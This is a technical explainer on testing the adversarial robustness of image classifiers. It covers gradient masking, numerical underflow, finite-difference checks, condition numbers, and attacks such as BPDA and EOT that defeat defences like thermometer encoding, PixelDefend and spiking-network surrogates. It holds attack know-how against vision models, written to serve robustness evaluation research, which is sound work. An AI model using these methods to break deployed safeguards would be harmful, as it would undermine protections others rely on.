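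Tiny gradient entries do not directly weaken an attack that uses only their signs, because an entry of 10⁻³⁰ moves a pixel as far as an entry of 1. But they mean that the computation is close to the smallest values its number format can represent, and an attack whose steps are proportional to the gradient will hardly change the image.

The next check is to repeat the attack in float64 from the same starting points. Float32 weights and images convert to float64 exactly, so the network computes the same function with smaller rounding errors. Another run in full float32, with TensorFloat-32 and mixed precision (which runs some layers in 16 bits) switched off, can show whether those modes alone caused the problem. Any new adversarial examples must then be tested on the original model, because its robustness is in dispute.

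If the float64 attack does better, rounding or underflow was hiding adversarial examples. If it does no better, rounding and underflow probably weren't hiding any, unless the logits are very large. Logit gaps in the thousands, like those of the neural level sets model, cause underflow even in float64.

Dividing the logits by a constant before the softmax can work for logit gaps of any size. The evaluator tries several constants, preferably powers of 2, because dividing by these normally adds no rounding error. With two classes, the scale affects only the length of the cross-entropy gradient, so in exact arithmetic an attack that uses only the gradient's signs would take the same path at every scale. Any difference in its result therefore comes from numerical error. With more classes, the scale also changes how much each wrong class counts, so a gain of a point or two in attack success could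 come from either effect. A gain of 30 points on images that had zero gradients before scaling is clear evidence of numerical error.

### Comparing the gradient with finite differences

None of these checks will reliably find a mistake in the backward pass, the code that computes the gradient. For that, the evaluator can change a pixel slightly in both directions and measure the slope directly. Let $f$ be the difference between two logits as a function of one pixel. The central difference with step $h$ is

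$$\frac{f(x+h)-f(x-h)}{2h} = f'(x) + \frac{h^2}{6}f'''(x) + \dots$$

The second term on the right is the error from taking a finite step, and it shrinks with $h$. Rounding error grows instead. If the computer returns each value of $f$ with an error of up to $u|f|$, where $u$ is the machine precision, dividing by $2h$ turns the two errors into as much as $u|f|/h$. The total error is then at most about

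$$E(h) = \frac{h^2}{6}|f'''| + \frac{u|f|}{h}, \qquad \text{which is smallest at} \qquad h^* = \left(\frac{3u|f|}{|f'''|}\right)^{1/3}.$$

When $f$ and $f'''$ are of similar size, the best step is roughly the cube root of $u$, or about 0.005 in float32 ($u = 2^{-23}$) and 0.000006 in float64 ($u = 2^{-52}$). Rounding errors accumulate over the layers of a deep network, so the best step may be larger.

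A step of 0.005 is not small for an image, since it is more than one 8-bit brightness level (1/255, or about 0.0039) and about a sixth of the usual CIFAR-10 budget. If the model first rounds its input to 8 bits, a step of 0.005 moves the rounded pixel by one level each way, but the formula divides as if it had moved 1.28 levels, so the slope comes out about a fifth too small. A step of 0.000006 doesn't change the rounded pixel, so the slope is zero. For such a model, a step of exactly 1/255 is the sensible choice.

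Finite differences can be accurate enough to use in an attack. *Adversarial Ink* (Beerens and Higham, 2023) replaced the exact derivatives of two MNIST networks with one-sided differences, using a step of 0.001, and the attacks performed essentially the same.

A finite-difference check can easily give a false pass in two ways. The first is to take differences of the cross-entropy loss instead of the logits. At a logit gap of 120, the loss and its computed gradient both round to zero in float32, so the finite differences are also zero and match the gradient. The second is to test only the direction the attack would take. Checking every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image takes 6,144 runs of the network. A quicker check moves all the pixels at once along a vector $v$ and compares the measured slope with $\nabla f \cdot v$. But if $v$ is the sign of the computed gradient, any pixel that the backward pass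 has wrongly dropped has a sign of zero and doesn't move, so the check misses the error. Random vectors of +1s and −1s will usually expose it.

An occasional mismatch between the measured slope and the gradient is not a concern, because ReLU networks have kinks and a step across a kink averages two different slopes. If the mismatch persists over many directions and several step sizes, the backward pass is wrong. If repeating the measurement with the same step gives a different slope each time, the model is randomised or the step is too small for the number format.

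Together, the results separate faults that can all produce the same inflated robust accuracy. In this table, the finite differences are of logits:

| Fault | Zero gradients | Attack in float64 | Attack with logits scaled down | Finite differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax underflow, logit gap 120 | many | stronger | stronger | agree |
| Softmax underflow, logit gap 2,000 | many | unchanged | stronger | agree |
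| Saturated sigmoids inside the network | many | often stronger | unchanged | usually agree |
| Mistake in the backward pass | few or many | unchanged | little changed | disagree |
| Search too short | few | unchanged | little changed | agree |

### The condition number of a network

Once the derivatives are correct, they can be used to measure how sensitive the network is. Let $F(x)$ be the vector of logits and $J(x)$ its Jacobian, the matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the derivative of logit $i$ with respect to pixel $j$. The condition number of the network at the image $x$ is

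$$\kappa(x) = \frac{\|J(x)\|\,\|x\|}{\|F(x)\|},$$

with Euclidean lengths for the vectors and the largest singular value (the most that the matrix can stretch any vector) for $J$. If κ is 10, changing the image by 1% of its length can change the logits by up to about 10% of theirs.

For the two-pixel linear model of the previous section, with logits $c(u-v)$ and $c(v-u)$, the condition number κ at the input (0.6, 0.5) is about 11 for every value of $c$, so rescaling the logits does not affect it. But adding 10 to both logits at $c = 1$ lowers κ to 0.11 without changing the model's answer to any input. A low condition number is therefore weak evidence that the decision boundary is far away.

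Beerens and Higham tested how well the condition number κ predicts vulnerability within one network. They attacked 1,000 MNIST digits that a small network classified correctly, repeatedly approximating the network as linear and solving for the smallest change that would alter its answer. The correlation between κ and the relative size of the perturbation was −0.52. More sensitive images tended to need smaller changes, but a straight-line fit explains only about a quarter of the variation. For attacks that change each pixel in proportion to its own brightness, which leaves a black background black, they used a matching condition number and found weaker correlations of −0.33 and −0.34. They suggest this is because these perturbations are larger, which makes the linear approximation less accurate.

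A condition number also indicates how much precision a computation loses. In *An Estimator for the Sensitivity to Perturbations of Deep Neural Networks*, Maheshwari, Malaya and colleagues (2023) estimated the condition numbers of two older networks on 16,500 ImageNet photographs. They perturbed each photograph with DeepFool, another attack that repeatedly treats the network as linear, and divided the relative change in the logits by the relative change in the image. The number of bits needed is the base-2 logarithm of this ratio, rounded up, plus one.

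| | AlexNet | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Average ratio | 102 | 117 |
| Bits needed on average | 8 | 8 |
| Largest ratio | 651 | 825 |
| Bits needed at worst | 11 | 11 |
| Average ratio for random perturbations | under 2 | about 3 |

By this estimate, float32 has more than enough bits, TensorFloat-32 has just enough for the worst case, and bfloat16 has just enough for the average case. These estimates probably overstate the effect of rounding, because ordinary rounding errors resemble random perturbations more than DeepFool's. They also cover only errors in the input, not those that arise in the layers.

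### When the attack's own problem is badly conditioned

Conditioning can describe either the network or the attack's optimisation problem. A high condition number of the network tends to make adversarial examples easier to reach. If the optimisation problem is badly conditioned, meaning that the loss curves much more sharply in some directions than in others, the attack takes longer to find them, even with an exact gradient.

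Suppose the loss near an image depends on two pixels as

$$\ell(u,v) = u + v - 50(u-v)^2 .$$

This is a narrow ridge that rises along the line $u = v$. An attack starts where $u$ exceeds $v$ by 0.02 and takes signed steps of 0.02. The gradient there is (−1, 3), so $u$ falls and $v$ rises, leaving $v$ above $u$ by 0.02. The gradient is now (3, −1), so the next step undoes the first, and the attack jumps back and forth across the ridge and never climbs it. With steps of 0.002, the attack gets close enough to the top of the ridge in three steps, then climbs steadily.

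Extra precision would not help here, and finite differences would confirm that the gradient is right. Possible remedies are smaller steps, more steps, or momentum, which averages the direction over several steps and cancels the zigzag.

### Do well-conditioned weights make a network robust?

Several papers claim that a network becomes more robust if its weight matrices have low condition numbers. A matrix's condition number is its largest singular value divided by its smallest, and the best possible value is 1. *Neural Networks in Adversarial Setting and Ill-Conditioned Weight Space* (Singh, Sinha and Krishnamurthy, 2018) adds a training penalty that pushes every layer towards a condition number of 1. The paper tests this penalty against FGSM, FGSM after a random step, an iterative attack of 2 to 9 steps, and a transfer attack from a substitute network. On MNIST, the penalty raised accuracy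 under the iterative attack from 20.5% to 46.4% at a perturbation budget of 0.1, but only from 0.7% to 3.2% at 0.15.

Their results with adversarial training are harder to square with the theory. These are for a convolutional network on MNIST:

| | Ordinary training | With penalty | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest condition number of any layer | 17.6 | 3.7 | 121.8 | 23.5 |
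| FGSM accuracy at 0.1 (%) | 79.1 | 87.6 | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| FGSM accuracy at 0.3 (%) | 2.4 | 2.8 | 87.3 | 97.9 |

The adversarially trained network has by far the worst condition number, yet it withstands FGSM far better than the network with the penalty alone. In the last column, accuracy rises with the perturbation budget, as it did for one of the ballot readers, so FGSM must have missed adversarial examples. Singh and colleagues tried the iterative attack only on the two networks without adversarial training.

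The theory also has a gap, because a matrix's condition number measures how unevenly it stretches its inputs, not how much. Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, point out that if the largest singular value is about 1, a matrix with a high condition number barely reacts to some changes and amplifies none. A matrix that multiplies everything by 1,000 has a perfect condition number of 1.

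*Robust Low-Rank Training via Approximate Orthonormal Constraints* (Savostianova, Ceruti and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for many common activation functions, the condition number of the whole network is at most a constant times the product of its layers' condition numbers. This is only an upper limit, so badly conditioned layers do not show that a network is fragile.

Savostianova and colleagues' experiments, which used only FGSM, give little reason to think that conditioning is decisive. Two existing training methods that force every layer's condition number to be exactly 1 scored 45.1% and 41.2% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.006, while the ordinary network scored 46.4%. On MNIST at 0.06, the same two methods scored 95.0% and 62.6%, a 32-point difference despite identical condition numbers. The researchers' own method, which also compresses the network, did best on CIFAR-10 with condition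 numbers of up to 1.1, scoring 52.1%. Its score fell to 41.6% with condition numbers of exactly 1.

The best-tested claim comes from Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number*. They adversarially trained networks with 90% or 95% of the weights removed, and attacked them with FGSM, PGD, APGD, a margin-based attack, a black-box attack limited to 100 queries, and AutoAttack. In a large CIFAR-10 network with 95% of its weights removed, their "condition number constraint" raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 45.6% to 53.5%. That is a substantial gain under a respectable test, but the constraint is

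$$\sum_{l} \log\big(\tau + \|W_l\|_F^2\big),$$

where τ is a small constant and $\|W_l\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared weights in layer $l$. Dividing a weight matrix by 10 lowers this penalty and leaves its condition number exactly as it was. Feng and colleagues report that condition numbers also stayed low during training, but what they tested was a penalty on large weights. It may well have helped for that reason alone.

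### Why a small derivative does not mean a distant boundary

Even a correct derivative describes only the immediate surroundings of an image. Let $g$ be the correct logit minus the largest rival, so that the model is wrong when $g$ is negative. Suppose that moving every pixel by $t$ in the worst direction gives

$$g(t) = 1 - 0.01\,t - 0.5\,\mathrm{round}(100\,t),$$

where round gives the nearest whole number. This is a staircase with very slightly sloping steps. At $t = 0$ the derivative is −0.01, which suggests that the boundary lies at $t = 100$, a hundred times further than any pixel can move. In fact $g$ drops by a half just after 0.005 and turns negative just after 0.015, which is about half the usual CIFAR-10 budget.

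Counting zeros finds nothing wrong here, because the slope is not zero. Higher precision and rescaled logits don't help either. Whether finite differences reveal the problem depends on the step:

| Step $h$ | Measured slope | Distance this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000006 | −0.01 | 100 |
| 0.001 | −0.01 | 100 |
| 0.01 | −50.01 | 0.02 |

The smallest step is the best one for checking a derivative in float64, but it is useless for finding this boundary. Repeating the comparison with steps up to the size of the perturbation budget is therefore worthwhile, because it tests whether a correct gradient is still informative at the distances an attack can cover.

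Measuring the gradient at more points may not help. The CLEVER score uses gradients at many random points near an image to estimate how large a perturbation must be to fool a network. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) showed that masking can make this estimate too large. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replies that CLEVER uses logits, which avoids saturation at the output, and that random sampling is likely to escape a small masked region. It remains concerned about models that round their input, because automatic differentiation cannot handle a step function. In the example above, the slope is −0.01 everywhere except at the jumps, and a random point will almost never land on a jump.

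### The margin-to-gradient ratio

Dividing the margin by the size of its gradient gives an estimate of the distance to the boundary that does not depend on the scale of the logits. For a budget that limits each pixel separately, the ratio is

$$r(x) = \min_{i \ne y} \frac{z_y - z_i}{\|\nabla_x (z_y - z_i)\|_1},$$

where the denominator is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Moving every pixel by $r$ in the worst direction lowers a linear margin by $r$ times that sum, which brings it to zero. For a linear classifier, $r$ is therefore the exact distance to the decision boundary, as long as no pixel runs into the limits of 0 and 1.

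In the two-pixel model, the margin is $0.2c$ and the denominator is $4c$, so the ratio is 0.05 for every $c$. This is the true distance, even at $c = 600$, where the cross-entropy gradient in float32 is zero. Adding 10 to both logits, which reduced the condition number a hundredfold, does not change the ratio.

The ratio is most informative when it is smaller than the perturbation budget on an image that the attack failed to break. According to the linear estimate, an adversarial example then exists within the budget. The evaluator can look for it by moving every pixel by slightly more than $r$ and classifying the result. If this works on many images, the original attack was faulty. It can fail because real networks are not linear and the gradient may be wrong.

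A ratio larger than the budget does not prove robustness. The ratio is 100 for the staircase, and it is infinite for a network whose internal activations are so saturated that the gradient is zero. Even on ordinary networks, a single linear estimate tends to be too large. When Beerens and Higham replaced one linear step with about 30 smaller ones, recomputing the derivatives each time, their attack found significantly smaller perturbations. The ratio would be a guarantee only if its denominator were a proven limit on how fast the margin can change anywhere within the budget, and measurements at a single image cannot establish that limit.

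## How is a defence attacked when its gradient is missing, wrong or vanishing?

If the checks show that a gradient is useless, the attacker has to find another direction to follow. In their 2018 review, Athalye and colleagues developed ways of doing this and tried them on nine defences from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018, all with claimed but unproven white-box robustness. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks completely broke six of these and partly broke the other, each within the perturbation budget its designers had chosen.

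| Defence | Images | Budget | Claimed accuracy (%) | Accuracy in the review (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 50 | 0 |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | smallest tested | over 60 | 0 |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0.031 | 32.8 | 0 |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | – | 0 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | – | 5 |
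| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 46 | 9 |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 0.005 (L2) | – | 55 |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 47 | 47 |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 16 | 15 |

An L2 budget limits the overall size of the change instead of the change to each pixel. A dash means the review's main text gives no claimed accuracy. The table leaves out versions of the defences that some designers combined with adversarial training.

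Random resizing and stochastic activation pruning make random choices for each image. Expectation over transformation (EOT) defeated them by following the gradient averaged over that randomness. Local intrinsic dimensionality detects adversarial examples from their distances to neighbouring inputs, and its inventors did not present it as a defence. Examples that the unprotected classifier misclassified with high confidence also evaded the detector, so the attackers didn't need to know it was there.

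The two defences that withstood attack are both forms of adversarial training. The standard form generates adversarial examples with PGD while the network learns. The cascade version uses an iterative attack on a first network to generate some of the examples for training a second. The rest come from single-step attacks, which need less computation. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce either defence's accuracy below the claimed level, but the cascade claim was modest, since standard adversarial training keeps over 70% accuracy at the same perturbation budget of 0.015. Adversarial training has also remained effective, and the large network in the earlier comparison of loss functions relies on it.

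### Running the defence forwards and a stand-in backwards

Many defences clean up the image before an ordinary classifier receives it. Call the cleaning step $g$ and the classifier $f$, so that the defended model computes $f(g(x))$. If $g$ rounds or compresses the image, its derivative is zero or undefined, and the chain rule passes nothing useful back to the pixels. But a cleaning step has to leave normal images looking much the same, so $g(x) \approx x$, and the derivative of $x$ with respect to itself is 1. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) uses this 1 in place of the missing derivative. One step of the attack works like this:

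1. Run the real defence on the current image $x$ to get $g(x)$.
2. Run the classifier on $g(x)$ and compute the loss.
3. Differentiate the loss with respect to $g(x)$, which involves only the classifier.
4. Use the result as if it were the gradient for $x$, take a small step, and clip $x$ to the budget.

As an example, put the eight-level rounding described earlier (to the nearest of 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1) in front of the two-pixel linear classifier with logits $u - v$ and $v - u$. The image is (0.55, 0.45), the budget is 0.06 and the step size is 0.02. Ordinary PGD never moves here, but BPDA lowers $u$ and raises $v$:

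| Step | Pixels | Rounded pixels | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55, 0.45 | 4/7, 3/7 | class 0, correct |
| 1 | 0.53, 0.47 | 4/7, 3/7 | class 0, correct |
| 2 | 0.51, 0.49 | 4/7, 3/7 | class 0, correct |
| 3 | 0.49, 0.51 | 3/7, 4/7 | class 1, wrong |

The first two steps don't change the logits. The attack succeeds because it keeps these small changes in the unrounded image until they add up to enough to round to a different level.

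The stand-in can be something other than the identity, and the awkward step can come anywhere in the network. Suppose that one layer has no useful derivative. The attacker looks for a smooth function $s$ that roughly matches the layer, and computes

$$\nabla_x \ell \;\approx\; J_{\text{before}}^{\top}\, J_s^{\top}\, \nabla_a \ell ,$$

where $a$ is the output of the real layer, $J_s$ is the Jacobian of the stand-in, and $J_{\text{before}}$ is the Jacobian of everything that comes before it. All the derivatives use values from a forward run of the real network. Athalye and colleagues note that the same replacement can help with a layer that does have a derivative, but a misleading one.

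Using the stand-in on the forward pass too would be simpler, but the attack would then target a different model. With the identity as the stand-in, the attacker would attack the classifier without the cleaning step and hope that this step doesn't undo the perturbation. Athalye and colleagues found that using the stand-in on both passes was completely ineffective against PixelDefend and many times less effective than BPDA against thermometer encoding.

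BPDA can fail if the slope of the stand-in is badly wrong. For example, a defence might turn every image into its negative, replacing each pixel value $u$ with $1-u$, before passing it to a classifier trained on negatives. Using the identity as the stand-in would then give the gradient the wrong sign for every pixel. The right stand-in is obvious here, but for a more complicated defence the attacker may not find it, and the model will look robust. Smaller errors mostly slow the attack, because each step is slightly off and more steps are needed. The attacks in the review ran for between 100 and 10,000 steps.

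### Thermometer encoding

Thermometer encoding needs a stand-in other than the identity because it replaces each pixel value with a list of zeros and ones. With $l$ levels, element $k$ of the list for a pixel value $u$ is

$$\tau(u)_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } u > k/l, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

With ten levels, a pixel of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. At a budget of 0.031, an attacker cannot change this code, because the nearest thresholds, 0.6 and 0.7, are both more than 0.031 away. But the attacker can push a pixel of 0.68 past 0.7, which changes the seventh digit to 1. The designers wanted to break the nearly linear response of neural networks to their inputs, which, according to one theory, causes adversarial examples.

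The stand-in that Athalye and colleagues chose is

$$\hat\tau(u)_k = \min\big(\max(u - k/l,\, 0),\, 1\big).$$

For 0.66 this gives 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and four zeros. Rounding each element up gives the real code. The review rounds them down, which would make every element zero and is presumably a slip. The stand-in has slope 1 for the six elements that are on and 0 for the other four, so the pixel's gradient is the sum of the loss gradients for those six.

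This is a crude guide. For the pixel at 0.68, it leaves out the seventh element, which is the only one the attacker can change. It may work because neighbouring elements tend to affect the logits in similar ways.

The designers had tested their defence with their own attack on the encoded values. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 0.031, a network without adversarial training kept 50% accuracy under that attack. BPDA reduced the accuracy to 1% at half the budget and 0% at the full budget, so the encoding gave no measurable protection.

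The designers claimed 80% accuracy under attack for a network that they had also trained against their own attack. Athalye and colleagues reproduced this figure, then lowered it to 30% with BPDA. That is 17 points below what adversarial training achieves without the encoding, probably because the network had learned to resist only the weak attack used in training.

The designers should have seen from their own results that the true robust accuracy could not be 80%, because adversarial examples made on an ordinary adversarially trained network reduced the encoded network's accuracy to 67%. As with the network that Papernot and colleagues trained, the attack with less information was more effective.

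### Compressing and rebuilding the image

The input-transformation defence in the review used five transformations to protect ImageNet classifiers. Three were standard: cropping and rescaling, bit-depth reduction, and JPEG compression. The other two were total variance minimisation, which drops random pixels and fills the gaps smoothly, and image quilting, which rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean images.

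Bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression barely change an image, so BPDA with the identity function is enough to break them. Quilting and total variance minimisation are random as well as non-differentiable, so Athalye and colleagues combined BPDA with EOT. Accuracy under the strongest defence fell to 0%, and the attack always produced the wrong class the attacker had chosen. They concede that quilting may do better against an attacker who doesn't know exactly how it works.

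### Defences that run an optimisation of their own

Some defences clean the image with a long computation. Each stage may have a good derivative, but the chain rule multiplies these derivatives together. Over 100 stages, the gradient shrinks by a factor of about 10³⁰ if each stage halves any change in its input, and grows by a factor of about 4 × 10¹⁷ if each stage enlarges the change by half.

PixelDefend is a defence of this kind. It uses a generative model, which estimates how probable an image is, to search for a more probable image within a small distance of the input. Its designers dismissed differentiating through the whole search because the gradients would vanish and it would take too much computation. But the search cannot move far from the input, so an attacker can run it forwards and approximate it on the backward pass.

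Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to reduce the accuracy of an ordinarily trained ResNet with PixelDefend from the claimed 46% to 9%. Uesato and colleagues had started from a higher claim of 75%. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network gave no extra robustness. Diffusion purification, a more recent defence, has a similar structure but uses many denoising steps instead of the search.

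Defense-GAN has a generator $G$ that turns a list of numbers $z$ into a picture of a digit. The defence uses gradient descent to search for the $z$ whose picture is closest to the input, then classifies $G(z)$ instead of the input.

To avoid differentiating through this search, Athalye and colleagues changed what the attacker searches over, a technique known as reparameterisation. The attacker writes the image as $x = h(z)$, where $h$ is differentiable and the cleaning step leaves its outputs alone, so that $g(h(z)) = h(z)$. Then

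$$f\big(g(h(z))\big) = f\big(h(z)\big),$$

and the gradient with respect to $z$ never passes through $g$. For Defense-GAN, $h$ is the generator itself. The attacker looks for a $z$ whose picture is close to the original digit but fools the classifier.

Defense-GAN's generator can produce pictures that fool the classifier. A perfect version of the defence would return these pictures unchanged, so its robust accuracy would be 0%. The real version searches imperfectly and often returns a slightly different picture, which can undo the attack. Athalye and colleagues therefore used BPDA instead, which succeeded only 45% of the time. The remaining 55% robustness is odd because improving the defence's search would presumably reduce it.

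### Spiking networks, where every gradient is a stand-in

Every neuron in a spiking neural network has the problem that thermometer encoding creates at the input. These networks imitate the pulses of biological neurons, mainly to save energy on specialised chips. Each neuron has a membrane potential $V$, which builds up from incoming pulses and, in most models, leaks away over a few time steps, typically four or eight. The neuron outputs a 1 and resets if $V$ exceeds a threshold, and outputs a 0 otherwise.

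The output is therefore a step function of $V$, with a derivative of zero everywhere except at the threshold. Even training needs a stand-in, which the field calls a surrogate gradient. One common choice is a triangle,

$$h(d) = \frac{\max(\gamma - |d|,\, 0)}{\gamma^2}, \qquad d = V - V_{\text{threshold}},$$

which is zero for any neuron whose potential is further than $\gamma$ from the threshold. An attack that runs the real network forwards and uses a surrogate backwards is BPDA under another name.

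The surrogate used in training may work poorly in an attack. *Attacking the Spike* (2022) tried seven surrogates with APGD, changing only the backward pass, and found that the choice greatly affected the success rate. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion* (2023) also got stronger attacks by varying the surrogate's shape. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that reusing the training surrogate may "give a false sense of security", and tries several surrogates until one succeeds.

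Other attacks change the gradient approximation. *Rate Gradient Approximation Attack Threats Deep Spiking Neural Networks* (Bu, Ding and colleagues, 2023) uses the average firing rates of neurons instead of individual spikes, and *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) adapts the surrogate gradient to the membrane potentials.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, go further and give every neuron its own surrogate at every time step. A narrow surrogate is closer to the real step, but it passes back almost nothing from neurons far from the threshold. For an arctangent-type surrogate with sharpness $\alpha$, the share of its area that lies within a distance $d$ of the threshold is

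$$G(d) = \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\!\Big(\frac{\pi \alpha d}{2}\Big).$$

They use this share to measure how far the gradient has vanished at $d$. Setting it to a constant $A$ and solving for the sharpness gives

$$\alpha = \frac{2}{\pi d}\tan\!\Big(\frac{\pi A}{2}\Big).$$

The attack keeps a running average of each neuron's distance from the threshold and uses it as $d$, with a small allowance for variation. If $A$ is 0.5, a neuron that stays about 0.1 from the threshold gets $\alpha = 6.4$, and a neuron that stays about 2 away gets $\alpha = 0.32$. The slope at the second neuron is 0.08, ten times what it would be with $\alpha = 6.4$. The triangle with $\gamma = 1$ would give a slope of zero there.

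Wang, Zhao and colleagues combined this with a new version of PGD that adapts its step for each pixel. They ran 100 steps at a budget of 8/255 on networks with various kinds of adversarial training. These are attack success rates on CIFAR-10, in per cent:

| Training | APGD, training surrogate | APGD, adaptive surrogate | New PGD, adaptive surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 75.38 | 84.06 | 88.44 |
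| With a limit on each layer's sensitivity | 70.81 | 81.49 | 86.44 |
| With a penalty that makes gradients sparse | 60.82 | 73.76 | 77.00 |
| TRADES | 66.27 | 75.91 | 79.56 |

The better attack adds at least 13 points in every row, and Wang, Zhao and colleagues conclude that researchers have significantly overestimated the robustness of spiking networks. But an attack designed for these networks is not always stronger. With APGD, Bu and colleagues' firing-rate method succeeded only 63.94% of the time on the first network, less often than the training surrogate. The comparison omits networks without adversarial training because APGD with many steps and a basic surrogate often reaches 100% success against them.

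### Is a sparse surrogate gradient a sign of robustness?

Some recent defences deliberately make the surrogate gradient smaller. *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes threshold guarding optimisation (TGO), which penalises membrane potentials near the threshold and adds random noise to the neurons. *MPD-SGR* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) penalises the share of membrane potentials that fall where the triangle surrogate is non-zero. Both papers argue that a smaller gradient limits how far an attack can move the network's output.

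The derivations of these methods assume that the network is a smooth function, but a spiking network isn't. Its true derivative is zero almost everywhere, with or without the defence. The methods shrink the surrogate gradient, but a small surrogate gradient does not stop the output from jumping when a neuron crosses its threshold.

A better argument is that a neuron far from its threshold needs a larger push to change its output, but this distance matters only relative to the size of the push. Suppose a neuron's potential is 0.5 above the threshold and an attacker can lower it by 0.6, enough to switch the neuron off. Scaling the neuron by four changes these numbers to 2 and 2.4, so the attacker can still switch it off. But the triangle surrogate with $\gamma = 1$ has fallen from 0.5 to 0, so the neuron no longer contributes to the attack's gradient. Multiplying the logits of an ordinary network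 by a constant has the same effect. Jiang and colleagues report that their penalty increases the spread of the potentials, as such scaling would. It also lowers their mean, so scaling probably doesn't fully explain the penalty's effect.

Attacks with more steps give a more direct test. Wang, Zhang and colleagues report these robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, in per cent:

| Training | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 40 steps |
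|---|---|---|---|---|
| TGO alone | 51.40 | 11.67 | 1.52 | 0.45 |
| Adversarial training alone | 39.14 | 21.15 | 14.41 | 12.93 |
| Adversarial training with TGO | 63.03 | 42.52 | 24.76 | 20.11 |

Almost all of TGO's robustness was spurious when it was used alone. Combined with adversarial training, TGO leads by 21 points after 7 steps but by only 7 points after 40, when its accuracy is still falling. On CIFAR-100 with another network, it loses its lead and trails by about one point after 40 steps.

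Wang, Zhang and colleagues also tested the two parts of TGO separately on that second network, combined with a variant of adversarial training. The penalty that moves potentials away from the threshold raised FGSM accuracy from 20.9% to 26.2% but lowered accuracy under 40-step PGD from 6.9% to 6.2%. A penalty that mainly hid the gradient would have this effect. Adding noise instead raised the 40-step PGD accuracy to 9.1%, although noise can also weaken an attack that doesn't average over it.

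Jiang and colleagues report that their defence shows none of the five warning signs of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues listed, but they did not fully establish this. Accuracy should reach zero with an unlimited budget, yet they count it as a pass when accuracy falls only to the level of random guessing as the budget grows. They also did not search for adversarial examples by random sampling, arguing that a defence can fail this test only if gradient attacks find nothing.

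They also tested several surrogates, but the networks in that comparison have different clean accuracies, so they were probably attacking a newly trained network each time. A comparison of two attacks on the same adversarially trained network is more useful. Seven steps of PGD reduced the network's accuracy to 28.94% using the triangle surrogate and to 43.12% using firing rates. A third approximation might reduce it below 28.94%.

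*Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) attributes the resilience of certain undefended spiking networks to sparse gradients, and checks gradient norms to rule out masking. This check can show that the surrogate gradient is not zero, but not that it points in a direction useful to an attacker.

The best evidence that sparse gradients bring some real robustness comes from Wang, Zhao and colleagues' stronger attack. On CIFAR-10, the network with the sparse-gradient penalty remained the hardest of the four to break. It kept about four fifths of its advantage over plain adversarial training, which was 14.6 points with the training surrogate and 11.4 points with the strongest attack. The penalty comes from an earlier defence, and the comparison does not include TGO or MPD-SGR.

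### A stronger attack that does less damage

In *Fluently Lying*, Kang and Baek (2026) argue that EMS-YOLO, a spiking network, does not mask its gradients, although it is plainly not robust. EMS-YOLO is an object detector, which draws labelled boxes around objects in an image. Ten steps of PGD at 8/255 reduced its mean average precision (mAP), a standard accuracy score for detectors, from 0.528 to 0.042, but removed only 29% of its detections. APGD with 100 steps removed 89% of the detections but left mAP slightly higher, at 0.056, which looks suspicious because a stronger attack should do more damage.

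Kang and Baek give three reasons to trust the gradient. Adversarial examples made on other detectors had no effect on EMS-YOLO. An extra loss term that disturbs the membrane potentials made a difference only on EMS-YOLO. More attack steps also removed more detections.

The last reason is convincing because the attack minimises the total confidence of the detections, and following the gradient evidently lowers it. The others are weaker. A transfer attack can fail even when the gradient is masked, because adversarial examples made for one model may not work on another. The extra loss term lowered precision by only about 0.013, which is within the variation of up to 0.03 between runs on clean images.

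The odd result can be explained without masking. The attack lowers the detector's confidence, but the score measures its precision, so a better optimiser can lower confidence more while lowering precision slightly less. Xia and colleagues' toy network had the same problem with cross-entropy.

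## How is a randomised defence tested fairly?

A randomised defence makes new random choices every time it classifies an image, such as how to crop the image, what noise to add or which of the network's neurons to switch off. In the white-box setting that Athalye and colleagues use, the attacker knows how the defence makes these choices but not which ones it will make next. An adversarial example therefore has to work against choices that the attacker has not seen.

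Suppose a defence runs one of two networks, A or B, with equal probability. An attacker can change one pixel by $t$, up to 0.06 in either direction. The margin, which is the rival logit minus the correct logit, is $-0.05 + 4t$ in network A and $-0.05 - 2t$ in network B, so both classify the original image correctly. If the defence runs many times and averages the logits, the averaged margin is $-0.05 + t$, and the attacker can cause an error by raising the pixel by more than 0.05.

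A single run doesn't show this. Its slope is 4 if the defence happens to pick A and −2 if it picks B, so the sign is wrong half the time. PGD with signed steps then moves the pixel up and down at random, and more steps do not help. Averaging the slope over $k$ runs does:

| Runs averaged ($k$) | Standard error of the slope | Chance of a wrong sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.95 | 17% |
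| 40 | 0.47 | 1.9% |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.04% |

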